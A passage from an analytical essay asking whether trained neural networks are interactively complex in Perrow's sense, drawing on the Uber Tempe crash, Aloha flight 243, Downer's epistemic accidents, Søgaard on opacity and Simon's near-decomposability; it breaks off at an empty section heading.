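On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the accident using 48 public documents, including the federal investigation, Uber's safety reviews and press reports.

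| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detects Herzberg. From here on it switches between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". |
| 1.5 seconds before | It labels her "other", treats her as a stationary object in the lane and slightly alters the car's planned motion. |
| 1.2 seconds before | It labels her a bicycle and recognises an emergency, but a rule delays any emergency action for one second. |
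| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends and an alarm sounds for the driver. The software does not brake hard, because its designers had ruled that out once a crash was imminent. |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 miles an hour. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The driver brakes. |

One interaction was between the part of the software that labelled objects and the part that predicted their paths. Whenever an object's label changed, the software could no longer use the record of its earlier movement for prediction. The designers had also not programmed the software to account for the possibility that a person in the road away from a crossing might be trying to cross, so it relied entirely on tracking to predict such a person's path. The changing labels and the loss of the record would each have mattered less without the other. Together they left the car without a predicted path for someone it had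 detected more than five seconds earlier.

The result then went to the braking system, which Uber's engineers had designed to wait one second so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. At 39 miles an hour, a car covers about 17 metres in one second. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Investigators concluded that Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death.

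The designers ruled out emergency braking in the final moments because they assumed that the driver would intervene. The software gave her no warning during the delay, and when the alarm finally sounded, she had a fifth of a second to react. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television programme. The software and the driver were safeguards that each depended on the other, and neither received any signal that the other was not working.

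Uber's decisions contributed to both. Five months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, reportedly in connection with an effort to log more miles. Press accounts also linked the limits on braking to a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Nobody routinely checked whether drivers were paying attention, and Uber had no formal safety plan for its road tests. Its drivers regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but the software still handled them poorly.

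These interactions resemble the ones Perrow describes. Nobody seems to have intended the combined effect of changing labels, lost tracking records and delayed braking, and the driver could not see it happening. It was probably not a normal accident by Perrow's stricter standard, though, since he reserved that term for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe. Macrae doesn't trace any of the interactions to the inside of a learned model, and the labels appear in his account only as outputs. A woman pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and features for the two could conceivably have competed inside the classifier, but that is a guess. The rest of the sequence makes sense without it, and engineers could have broken the sequence at several points without examining the inside of the classifier. This is good evidence for the component view as a way of preventing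 accidents. It is little help in judging whether the classifier was itself interactively complex, because preventing the accident would not have required knowing that.

### Who decides what a component is?

In a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aircraft accidents, Ladkin argues that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides up the system. An Airbus A320 has two computers of one type that control its elevators and ailerons. Suppose each is waiting for a message from the other, so neither sends anything and both wait forever. This is an interaction failure if each computer is treated as a component, since neither has failed, but a component failure if the pair is treated as one component of the flight controls. Ladkin doubts that any component is indivisible under every way of dividing up a system. Even a pilot has parts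 that affect one another, as when a heart attack impairs her judgement or a rush of adrenaline makes up for tiredness.

Interfaces can count as parts too. The short note *Perrow's `System Accidents'* makes this point about Perrow directly, and Ladkin's report argues for it with an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each output a zero when they receive a zero and otherwise do nothing. If each box's output is wired to the other's input, either zeros circulate forever or nothing ever happens. If the two inputs are instead wired together, and the two outputs are too, nothing can ever happen. The boxes are the same but the systems are different, so a full list of parts has to include the connection. A fault in the connection is then a fault in a part, and a determined analyst could redescribe any system accident as a component failure.

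The claim that a network's wrong output is a component failure depends on what the analyst counts as a component. It is true if the whole network is one component. An analyst who treats the network's layers or features as components may find that the same output came from an interaction among them.

Ladkin himself answers that the analyst's freedom is limited, since a description has to account for the failure it is meant to explain. Someone asked for two whole numbers that add up to 30 may choose 1 and 29 or 5 and 25, but the sum is fixed. He gives the example of the A320's spoilers, the wing panels that help the aircraft slow down. Suppose an analyst's list of the spoiler system's parts omits the computers that operate the spoilers, and an error in those computers keeps the spoilers shut. No part on the list has failed, and the specification was correct, so the list must be incomplete.

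By that test, treating the Uber car's classifier as a single part is enough to explain why wrong labels led to a death, but not why the labels were wrong. Dobbe's rule for choosing between such descriptions is to draw the boundary so that it includes conditions the designers have some control over. For now this favours the larger system. But the rule is meant for preventing accidents, and it can't show that the network lacks interactive complexity. Perrow did say that interactive complexity belongs to a system and not to a part, but a part can also be a system, as Downer's autopilot is. Asking whether a trained network is interactively complex already means treating the network as the system.

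### When one network does several jobs

Uber's engineers had divided driving into perception, prediction and planning, with a person to supervise. Investigators could find the interactions because they occurred at the boundaries between these parts, where investigators could read the rules and check the records. A general-purpose agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a job in many steps, may have few such boundaries. The same network can interpret the request, plan, choose each action and judge whether it worked. If Perrow's theory covers interactions between these tasks when separate components perform them, it seems arbitrary to exclude those interactions when one network performs them all.

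Kroll and colleagues say that treating a large model as a single component may seem to reduce the interactions, but that such a design packs "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion into one component". They argue that even good scores for the model would not make the whole system safe. An agent acts through accounts, files and other programs, and the damage it can do depends on what it can reach, who approves its actions and whether anyone can stop it. Engineers can also restore some boundaries between components. Macrae suggests separating the stages of medical diagnosis software, so that one network might mark up a scan and a doctor could inspect the marked scan before another network uses it to make the diagnosis.

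This seems right as safety advice, but the available methods are weakest for the systems it concerns. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or controllers that are part human and part AI. Their analysis also treats a controller's decision procedure and its model of the process as separate. An engineer who has written a thermostat's program can point to each, but the developers of a language model usually can't separate the two within the network. An analyst can therefore list ways either might go wrong but can't easily check them.

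Like the machine translation example, the reply doesn't settle whether merging several jobs into one network makes the interactions more or less complex. The Uber software lost track of Herzberg's movement because of a rule at the boundary between two modules, and a single network trained to drive from camera images need not contain such a rule. But other interactions may still occur inside the network, where no written rule describes them, and an analysis that treats the network as one component can't find them.

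## The view that opacity is a separate property

On a third view, networks are distinctive because they are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow or explain how they work. On this view, people who call networks interactively complex may have noticed a real property and given it the wrong name. A system can be opaque without having complex interactions, and it may fail because people hold a false belief about it, even if few of its parts affect one another.

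The distinction owes most to Downer, who wrote about aircraft, not neural networks. He accepted Perrow's theory but thought it missed a second kind of unavoidable accident. Perrow held that careful testing and inspection could in principle prevent accidents caused by the failure of a single component. Downer's counterexample was an aircraft whose fuselage broke open although careful engineers had good reasons to think it couldn't.

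### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The pilots managed to land, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had disappeared through the hole, and 65 people were injured.

Engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their metal skin crack, but they had two reasons not to worry much. First, they believed that cracks around rivet holes, though initially too small to detect, grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they became dangerous. Second, metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack got through, the straps were supposed to turn it so that the skin flapped open around one panel and released the air safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, because engineers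 expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade.

Boeing tested these expectations. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the holes stayed shorter than 40 inches. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, and no major cracks appeared. A normal flight puts the skin through one such cycle, so the test covered twice the design life. When some 737s in service approached their design life, Boeing tested an old airframe too, and it also performed as predicted.

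The Aloha aircraft had flown many cycles, but it differed from the test fuselage in other ways. It dated from 1969, it flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between the metal sheets of its skin had not bonded properly. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put strain on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed side by side along a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not contain. Testing a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory could not have revealed this kind of failure.

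Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had reasonable grounds for believing it. The assumption about cracks rested on laboratory research and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. Tests were unlikely to correct it, because engineers use their existing theories to decide what a test should include. Boeing counted pressure cycles and left out salt water and bad glue because the theory of the time treated pressure cycles as the main cause of fatigue. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) calls this the problem of relevance: the factors that might affect a test are potentially endless, and testers can control only some of them.

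The example is open to dispute, because federal investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance programme, and if better inspections would have found the cracks, the accident was avoidable. Downer notes that the airline claimed to have followed all the regulator's instructions and faced few sanctions, if any. He also says that his argument doesn't depend on this accident, because epistemic accidents must exist if false beliefs cause some accidents and even a very well-supported belief may be false. That reasoning is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how common such accidents are.

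### Five points of comparison

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Is the same accident likely to happen again? | No | Yes |
| Does it challenge what engineers believe about their designs? | No | Yes |
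| Does it teach them much? | No | Yes |

Nobody can foresee a normal accident because a complex system has far too many possible combinations of small faults to check. Epistemic accidents are also unforeseeable, but the reason is that engineers must build on theories that may be wrong and cannot tell in advance which ones are.

The second row of the table shows that a technology can be novel without being complex. An aircraft panel made from a new composite material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, but engineers lack the decades of experience with it that they have with aluminium. Downer therefore considers new materials a source of risk, whereas Perrow listed the aviation industry's exotic new materials among the things that made flying safer.

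The last three rows follow from the causes. A normal accident needs several ordinary faults to coincide, and the same combination may never occur again. Investigators learn little from it because they already knew that such faults occur, for example that valves sometimes stick. A false belief, however, affects every machine whose design relies on it. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up because stress had built up at the corners of its square windows. The wreckage was in the sea and investigators could not find the cause, so other Comets kept flying, and within four months a second one broke up in the same way. After Aloha, engineers had the damaged aircraft to examine, and they changed how they maintained ageing fuselages. Downer reported in 2010 that nothing like it had happened since.

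Downer applies the comparison to one of Perrow's own cases, the repeated accidents involving a faulty cargo-door latch on the DC-10 airliner. Perrow had discussed these as normal accidents. Downer reclassifies them as epistemic because the latch was a single point of failure and the accidents recurred.

### Ignorance and interaction in the same accident

At Three Mile Island, engineers understood the valves and pumps, but the operators could not make sense of how several faults had combined. In the Aloha aircraft, one structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue, but engineers had misunderstood how the fatigue would progress. If complex interactions and poor understanding of the parts can each occur without the other, then showing that people don't understand a neural network doesn't show that its parts interact in complex ways.

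The two accidents are less clear-cut examples than this contrast suggests. Salt water, poor glue, rivets and neighbouring cracks all affected one another in the Aloha fuselage, and nobody had planned or expected the result. A supporter of Perrow's theory could call that a complex interaction. Downer answers that the fuselage was a single structural element, but whether it counts as one depends on how finely the analyst divides the system, as with the Airbus computers that Ladkin discussed.

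The accident at Three Mile Island involved mistaken beliefs as well as an unlucky combination. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that the plant's designers had not conceived that pockets of steam might give the operators misleading information, or that the zirconium around the fuel might react with water. The Ohio handout, *Book Review*, says that this reaction released hydrogen, which exploded 33 hours into the accident and raised the pressure in the containment building to half of what it was designed to withstand. Part of the accident had also happened before, at Davis-Besse, where operators cut back the injection of water after the same kind of valve stuck. Engineers could learn from that incident that a full pressuriser doesn't mean a full core.

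A false belief can also be about an interaction. Downer's 2019 chapter describes a bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol, leaving a sludge that farmers could use as fertiliser. The American environmental regulator's first tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put sludge containing the live bacterium into ordinary soil, the bacterium interacted with the organisms there, and wheat in that soil died within two weeks. People dispute how close this came to a disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the regulator had formally approved field trials. But if the bacterium had escaped and killed crops, the cause would have been both an unplanned interaction and a reasonable belief that soil organisms didn't matter.

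Ignorance and interaction therefore often occur together, and sometimes the ignorance is about the interaction, but they are different properties, just as poor visibility and heavy traffic are different even when both contribute to a crash. Because the two properties overlap, networks can't simply be classed with either accident.

### Which accident does a network resemble?

At the level of arithmetic, a network seems closer to Three Mile Island. Each step is a multiplication, an addition or a simple fixed function, and engineers understand these operations better than they understood any valve. A failure is unlikely to teach them anything new about a single operation, but they may be surprised by what billions of operations do together.

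The comparison with Aloha is better at the level of features. Nobody has a complete list of what a network represents, and developers rely on tests to find out how it behaves, much as Boeing did with its fuselage. Those tests depend on assumptions about which examples to collect, how to label them, and whether they resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. In 2016, for instance, researchers trained a program to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The photographs of criminals came from the police, and the others were ordinary pictures. Critics concluded that the program had mainly learned to detect whether people were smiling. Testing it on more photographs from the same sources would not have exposed the mistake.

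Networks also fit Downer's prediction that innovative systems are more prone to epistemic accidents. He attributes the safety of airliners partly to what he calls innovative restraint. Manufacturers have used much the same design for decades, so lessons from old accidents still apply to new aircraft. Developers of language models do something closer to the opposite. A new model may have a familiar architecture, but training gives it different weights, and experience with its predecessor may be a poor guide to what it will do.

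But the Aloha fuselage was a clear example of ignorance without complexity only because it seemed to have few interacting parts. A network has billions of weights, and almost every neuron feeds many others. Like the fuselage, it is poorly understood, but it is not obviously simple.

### Perrow's transformation processes

Perrow lists limited understanding as one of the eight marks of an interactively complex system, which is a difficulty for the view that opacity is a separate property. He meant engineers' limited understanding as well as operators' confusion. Downer cites pages 85 and 86 of Perrow's book, where Perrow singles out transformation processes, such as chemical reactions in rockets and fission in power plants, which engineers don't fully understand and which contribute to failures.

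The Ohio handout explains the idea by comparing the assembly of a bridge with a chemical reaction or a turbulent flow. Builders can see how the pieces of a bridge go together, and if something goes wrong they have a fairly good chance of learning why. Nobody can see what is going on in a chemical reaction or a turbulent flow. Engineers may have designed the process by trial and error, and know that it works without completely understanding it. The handout adds that assembly typically involves far less complexity and coupling.

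This description almost fits neural network training. Engineers choose the ingredients and conditions, run the process, and get something that works for reasons they can't fully explain. If a reactor is more complex in Perrow's sense because nobody fully understands fission, it seems a network should be too, because nobody fully understands what it has learned.

In a footnote, Downer calls transformation processes known unknowns, because engineers are aware that they don't understand these processes. He says Perrow's theory does not account for the fact that "engineers do not understand the systems they do understand". Every technical system also has unknown unknowns, and these are what cause epistemic accidents.

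The reply explains why Perrow's theory doesn't cover Aloha, but it is less helpful for separating a network's opacity from its complexity. Developers say they can't explain most of what their networks do. By Downer's division, a network's opacity is therefore largely a known unknown, like fission, and Perrow did include that kind of ignorance. Separating opacity from complexity requires a different argument.

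A better argument starts from why limited understanding mattered in Perrow's plants. When operators lowered the fuel pressure in the reformer, its exit temperature did not fall. The staff had not understood how fuel and air affected each other, and their ignorance added to the plant's interactive complexity because it hid that interaction. If they had been wrong about how long a pipe would last, they would have been just as ignorant, but the pipe might have burst and caused damage in a familiar way. On this reading, limited understanding is a mark of complexity only when it concerns how parts affect one another. Perrow did not state that restriction, but without it, any poorly understood material would count towards complexity, and his distinction between system accidents and component failure accidents would be hard to maintain.

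### Strange errors

A network's opacity is a known unknown only in a qualified sense, because people can know that they don't understand a network without knowing how it will surprise them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, examine this situation in programs that sort inputs into categories. They call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if the program's answer would seem radically wrong to people who knew the right one.

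In the best-known example of such a mistake, researchers altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent probability. Researchers have also collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that a standard image classifier gets badly wrong. These classifiers are much older than today's leading models, so the examples are evidence that such errors exist, but not of how often they occur now.

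Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that it is important how well people can anticipate the kinds of errors a system makes, as well as how many it makes. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program in 990. People have a fair idea of how the doctor might go wrong, but not of how the program might. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. People who heard him do that would probably trust his other answers less.

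Rathkopf and Heinrichs's explanation is that networks and people may arrange categories differently. For a person, an elephant is close to a hippopotamus and a cube is far from both, but a network's second choice for a cube might be almost anything. A person also can't tell from the input when such a mistake is coming. Humphreys has suggested limiting strangeness by accepting a model only if its answer to every possible input is within some agreed distance δ of the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody could confirm this, because testers can't try every input and can report only that they have seen no answer beyond δ.

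So developers can know that a model is prone to strange errors (a known unknown) while having no idea what the next one will be (an unknown unknown). Similarly, before the Aloha accident, engineers who worked on metal fatigue admitted that their best calculations were informed guesses, but nobody suspected that small cracks would join up fast enough to make the tear straps ineffective.

By this definition, only some network failures are epistemic accidents. If developers had good evidence that a model would handle a certain kind of request safely, and it didn't, the failure counts because a well-founded belief proved false. If they never had grounds for a belief either way, the failure may be just as surprising, but it doesn't meet Downer's definition. Ignoring a warning can also disqualify a failure. Downer says that if regulators ignored the lesson about sterile soil and a later bacterium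 ruined the world's soils, that would not be an epistemic accident. Rathkopf and Heinrichs similarly think that people who know about strange errors are responsible for allowing for them, even though they can't predict any particular one.

Neither condition in the definition of strange error refers to interactions between a network's parts. A network might mistake a cube for a hippopotamus because hundreds of features combined in an unusual way, or because it had learned one misleading pattern. Someone would have to look inside the network to find out which, because the strangeness of the answer doesn't reveal the cause.

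### Does any kind of opacity entail complexity?

"Opaque" has several meanings, and perhaps one of them implies complex interactions. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides the opacity of networks into two kinds and mentions older definitions by Humphreys, Jenna Burrell and Kathleen Creel. The table lists these meanings with examples of systems that would be opaque in each sense without complex interactions. The last two examples are based on Søgaard's.

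| Kind of opacity | What people can't tell | Example without complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Humphreys's epistemic opacity | All the factors that bear on whether a process supports a conclusion | A metal panel whose ageing depends on conditions nobody has thought to test |
| Burrell's opacity to the recipient | How or why a program reached its decision about them | A short scoring rule that a bank keeps secret |
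| Creel's functional opacity | What procedure the system is following | A vast table of answers from an unknown source |
| Creel's structural opacity | How the software carries out the procedure | A long, badly documented program that does one thing after another |
| Creel's run opacity | What happened when the program ran on a particular machine | A calculation spoiled by one faulty chip |
| Søgaard's inference-opacity | Why, in general, an input leads to an output | A model that adds up the separate effects of a million words |
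| Søgaard's training-opacity | How the training data led to the values of the weights | A network with only two weights |

None of the seven entails interactive complexity. But an interactively complex system must be opaque to someone, because Perrow's definition requires interactions that people either can't see or can't immediately understand. This opacity may affect only the system's operators and last only a few hours.

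Søgaard supports his two entries with a test. He takes a model that everyone considers easy to understand, adds one property that people blame for the opacity of networks, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. The properties are size, continuous numbers, nonlinearity, hidden variables with no set meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. He concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that training in small batches is enough to make it training-opaque unless the method is guaranteed to reach the same result regardless of the order of the data. Even a network with two weights can be training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have changed each weight in an order nobody recorded.

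The result about size matters most here. One of Søgaard's test models is Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent. To judge whether a film review is favourable, it computes

score = log [P(favourable) / P(unfavourable)] + Σ log [P(word | favourable) / P(word | unfavourable)]

where the sum runs over the words in the review. If "good" is four times as common in favourable reviews, each appearance of it adds log 4, or about 1.4, whatever the other words are. It adds 1.4 even in the phrase "not good". The words do not interact at all in this model, which is one reason it makes mistakes.

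When a review is short, a person can explain the result by saying that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. Søgaard points out that when a long review contains many relevant words, nobody can keep the explanation in mind. He therefore counts a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters as opaque, although its parts are as independent as those of the loan program with a million weights.

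His standard for understanding is demanding. A person who can't hold a million numbers in mind can still look up any one of them, change a word and predict exactly how the score will change. The philosopher John Zerilli would call such a model intelligible, because someone can inspect it piece by piece, but not fathomable, because nobody can take it in all at once. Søgaard rejects Zerilli's use of linearity as the test of intelligibility, because a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions) is nonlinear and still perfectly clear.

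Something like Zerilli's distinction still seems useful for Perrow's purposes. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to predict the effect of reducing the flow of water, and they got it wrong. They didn't need to hold the whole plant in mind. Someone could correctly work out the effect of a comparable change to a large additive model. Such a model is opaque only because of its size, and that kind of opacity gives no particular reason to expect the surprises Perrow described. A system would be harder to manage if the effect of changing one part depended on the state of many others.

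Real networks may well be opaque both because of their size and because of how their parts affect one another. Søgaard says that dependencies between a network's parts add to its complexity, and that depth does too because deeper networks contain more interactions. He denies only that a network must have such interactions to be opaque. Developers might therefore be unable to explain a network for either reason or both, and their failure would look much the same in each case.

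## Does it matter that nobody designed the parts?

If some of a network's opacity comes from interactions between its parts, those interactions are still hard to classify, because Perrow's definition refers to unplanned interactions. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident could compare events with what engineers had intended each valve and pump to do, but nobody had such intentions for a network's neurons.

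The word "unplanned" can't separate complex interactions from linear ones inside a trained network. If it means only that nobody planned the interaction, it is true of every interaction in the network. It could instead mean that an interaction departed from a plan, but then it doesn't apply, because there was no plan.

### Three meanings of "unplanned"

The word is easiest to apply where a designer has tried to keep two things apart. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) gives the example of the HP-41C, a programmable calculator. Hewlett-Packard's engineers barred users from the part of its memory that held the system software. On some early machines, a mistake in the definition of certain keys let users create instructions that the engineers hadn't intended. These instructions could move the barrier and change settings behind it, even on machines without the mistake. Users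 gained control over individual dots in the printer's output and found new ways to crash the calculator.

A network's designers also set some barriers. In a language model that writes from left to right, for example, they prevent any position in the text from using information from later words. Within such limits, almost any part may affect the parts after it, and the architecture gives none of them a purpose. The arithmetic rules out whatever the designers forbade, so no interaction is unplanned relative to the architecture. But nobody planned what each part should do, and by that standard every interaction is unplanned.

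Whether being unplanned is enough to make an interaction complex depends on the wording of the definition. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, describes interactive complexity as "unfamiliar, unplanned, or invisible sequences" of interaction. Because of the "or", every interaction in a trained network would count, even one that researchers understood completely. Perrow's own wording is stricter. It pairs "unplanned" with "unexpected", and it also requires that people can't see the interaction or can't immediately understand it. Since every interaction in a network would be unplanned, whether one met the paired condition would depend only on whether it was unexpected.

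Even if "unplanned" doesn't apply to networks at all, an interaction can still be complex in Perrow's sense by being unfamiliar. But it is unclear what "unfamiliar" means for a process that runs millions of times a day without anyone watching it. Staff at a chemical plant become familiar with a sequence by carrying it out or seeing it happen, while a chatbot's users become familiar only with its answers.

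Under a third possible definition, an interaction is unplanned if designers and operators do not expect it. This makes "unplanned" and "unexpected" mean nearly the same thing, which is a slight drawback, but the definition applies to systems with or without a blueprint.

### What Perrow's examples allow

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that his theory concerns systems that "humans design, build and run". Engineers design a neural network's architecture, build the network by training it, and run it, so it fits this description even though training produced its parts. Perrow doesn't say that somebody must have designed each part.

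Perrow's chart of systems also includes some that people designed only in part. He places "DNA", presumably meaning genetic engineering, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. A genetic engineer may plan one change to a bacterium, but nobody planned the rest of the bacterium or the soil it might end up in. The chart also includes universities. People set up their departments and timetables, but much of what goes on between the staff follows no design, and Perrow says that universities value unexpected interactions.

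The clearest case in the article has no overall designer. A large reinsurance company (one that insures other insurers) collected premiums in many countries and found that it could earn more from trading the currencies than from insurance. It hired more traders and employed fewer property inspectors. The remaining inspectors lacked time to judge each property, and the company encouraged them to accept risky ones because more premiums meant more money to trade. Fires and explosions increased, but the currency gains more than covered the losses. Perrow says that open financial markets seem to "interact unexpectedly with plant safety". People concerned with factory safety would not have expected this interaction, but it did not depart from a plan, because nobody had planned a system that combined currency markets and factories.

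Another passage gives weaker support. Perrow says that some complex systems become loosely coupled "by design or just through adaptive evolution". He accepts that a system can change without a designer, but he is writing about coupling, and his example is air traffic control, which people changed deliberately. At the end of the article he mentions paths through a system that operators or customers discover but engineers never planned. He doesn't treat the lack of planning as a danger, and thinks such paths can make a system more resilient because people can use them when the usual ones fail.

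Perrow's examples therefore best fit a test of whether the interaction was expected. His article describes failures that interact in ways no one could anticipate when designing the system, writing procedures or training staff. This test is broader than whether the interaction was in the design. It also fits the case of the reactor's purified-water tap, which a designer had planned and the staff had forgotten.

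But an interaction can be unexpected either because it contradicts what someone believes or because nobody has thought about it. Perrow's cases include both. The designers at Three Mile Island had not thought of a reaction between zirconium and water, and during the emergency an adviser to the governor of Pennsylvania heard that it would not happen. In a network with billions of weights, nobody has thought about most of the interactions. If that were enough to make them unexpected, nearly all of them would qualify and the dilemma would return.

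It seems better to call an interaction unexpected only if it contradicts something that somebody believes and relies on. Developers might expect that training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't affect its translations, or a researcher might rely on a list of the features that affect a circuit. Oddly, this means a network about which nobody believed anything would contain no unexpected interactions, though it might still contain unfamiliar ones and would certainly be opaque.

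### Failure without a specification

Perrow defines system accidents as interactions between several failures. Engineers usually say that a component has failed when it doesn't do what its specification requires. A neuron's only specification is its arithmetic, which it always does correctly unless the computer has a fault. By this standard nothing inside a working network fails, so a system accident can't start there.

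One reply is that Perrow defines complex interactions without mentioning failure, so a network could be interactively complex even if it could never have a system accident of its own. Another reply, from system-safety engineers, is that accidents can happen even when every component works. Leveson and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Lowering its legs during descent produced brief false signals, which was normal behaviour for the legs. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines down and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their requirements, but the designers had not allowed for the effect of lowering the legs on the software that controlled the engines.

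This doesn't fully answer the objection. Investigators could tell that the lander's parts had worked as specified only because specifications existed. Neurons have none, so nobody can say whether one worked as specified. The explanation of the crash still applies to networks, though, because their developers can also fail to account for an interaction.

Leveson and colleagues' other example is closer to a network. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people made separate decisions about the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship. Each decision may have been correct given what the person making it could see. The decisions combined to cause the accident, although nobody had specified how they should fit together.

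Failure may also make sense without a specification, as it does in biology. A heart that stops pumping has failed, although nobody designed it, because hearts helped earlier animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, the job of a circuit in a network could be whatever it did in training that lowered the loss. A circuit that tracks open brackets has arguably failed if it loses count in a very long passage. Two such failures could combine into something like a system accident inside the network.

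The approach is less secure for networks than for hearts. A neuron may have lowered the loss in dozens of unrelated ways, and it may be unclear what it should do on an input unlike anything in the training data. An analyst would also need evidence of what the circuit did during training, not just a plausible story about the finished network. Without it, the analyst could call almost any unwelcome activity a failure in hindsight.

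### Parts without a designer

We have assumed so far that a network has parts that can interact. Its neurons and weights may be the wrong units, just as atoms would be the wrong units for describing a reactor. No design shows where a network's larger parts begin and end, so people need another way to identify them.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, offered one that depends on how strongly things interact. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, called a system nearly decomposable if it divides into groups whose members affect one another strongly and affect members of other groups only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Inside, good insulation separates the rooms, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat passes from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between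 them. The building is nearly decomposable into rooms if, for some small number ε,

rᵢⱼ ≤ ε whenever i and j are in different rooms

while the rates between neighbouring cubicles in the same room are much larger.

Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short time, and over a long time it responds only to the overall state of the others. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and the room next door has two at 12 and 10. After a few hours, the first room will be at about 25 degrees throughout and the second at about 11. After several days, all four cubicles will be close to 18 degrees. An observer needs only one thermometer in each room to predict the slow change.

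Living things have parts that nobody designed. According to Simon, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. Setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides a cell's chemistry into molecules. On a larger scale, cells form tissues and tissues form organs. In each case, the pattern of interaction is enough to identify the parts.

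Near-decomposability would help apply the word "unplanned" to a network whose parts nobody designed. If the network divided into nearly independent groups of parts, people could reasonably expect little interaction between the groups, and a strong effect of one on another would be a surprise even without a blueprint. If it didn't, its interactions might be the reason people can't understand it. Simon suspected that people may be largely unable to understand complex systems without such groups, because they would have to follow the elementary parts one by one. He admitted that this makes it hard to know how common such systems are, since people may mainly notice systems that do divide into groups.

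### Would training produce such parts?

Simon explained why he expected to find divisible systems in nature with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, and Simon estimates that he takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make one. Complex things that can form in stable stages will therefore appear much sooner than those that can't, even if chance alone brings the pieces together.

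This argument doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. All the weights are present from the start of training, and each update adjusts them together, so there is no half-assembled network to fall apart. Simon's example of a safe is closer. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. In gradient descent, the slope of the loss for each weight gives a similar hint of progress, although the best value of one weight, unlike the correct setting of a dial, usually depends on the others. Training can therefore succeed without first finding independent pieces.

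Evolution also keeps traits partly separate because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt notes that siblings typically differ at thousands of places in their genes, and that genes usually influence one another's effects. Children still resemble their parents, and they must if natural selection is to work, because it could not improve one trait if every reshuffling disturbed all the others. Gradient descent starts each step from the weights left by the last one, without reshuffling them, so a network's traits don't have to survive it.

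Designers also often prefer simplicity. Perrow says that most systems avoid interactive complexity if they can and become more linear over time, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. Ordinary training rewards a lower loss, not an arrangement that is easy to follow. These points don't show that trained networks lack separate parts, since separate parts might still be a good way to lower the loss, but they do mean that the modularity of living things is weak evidence for the modularity of networks.

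### Divisions that don't coincide

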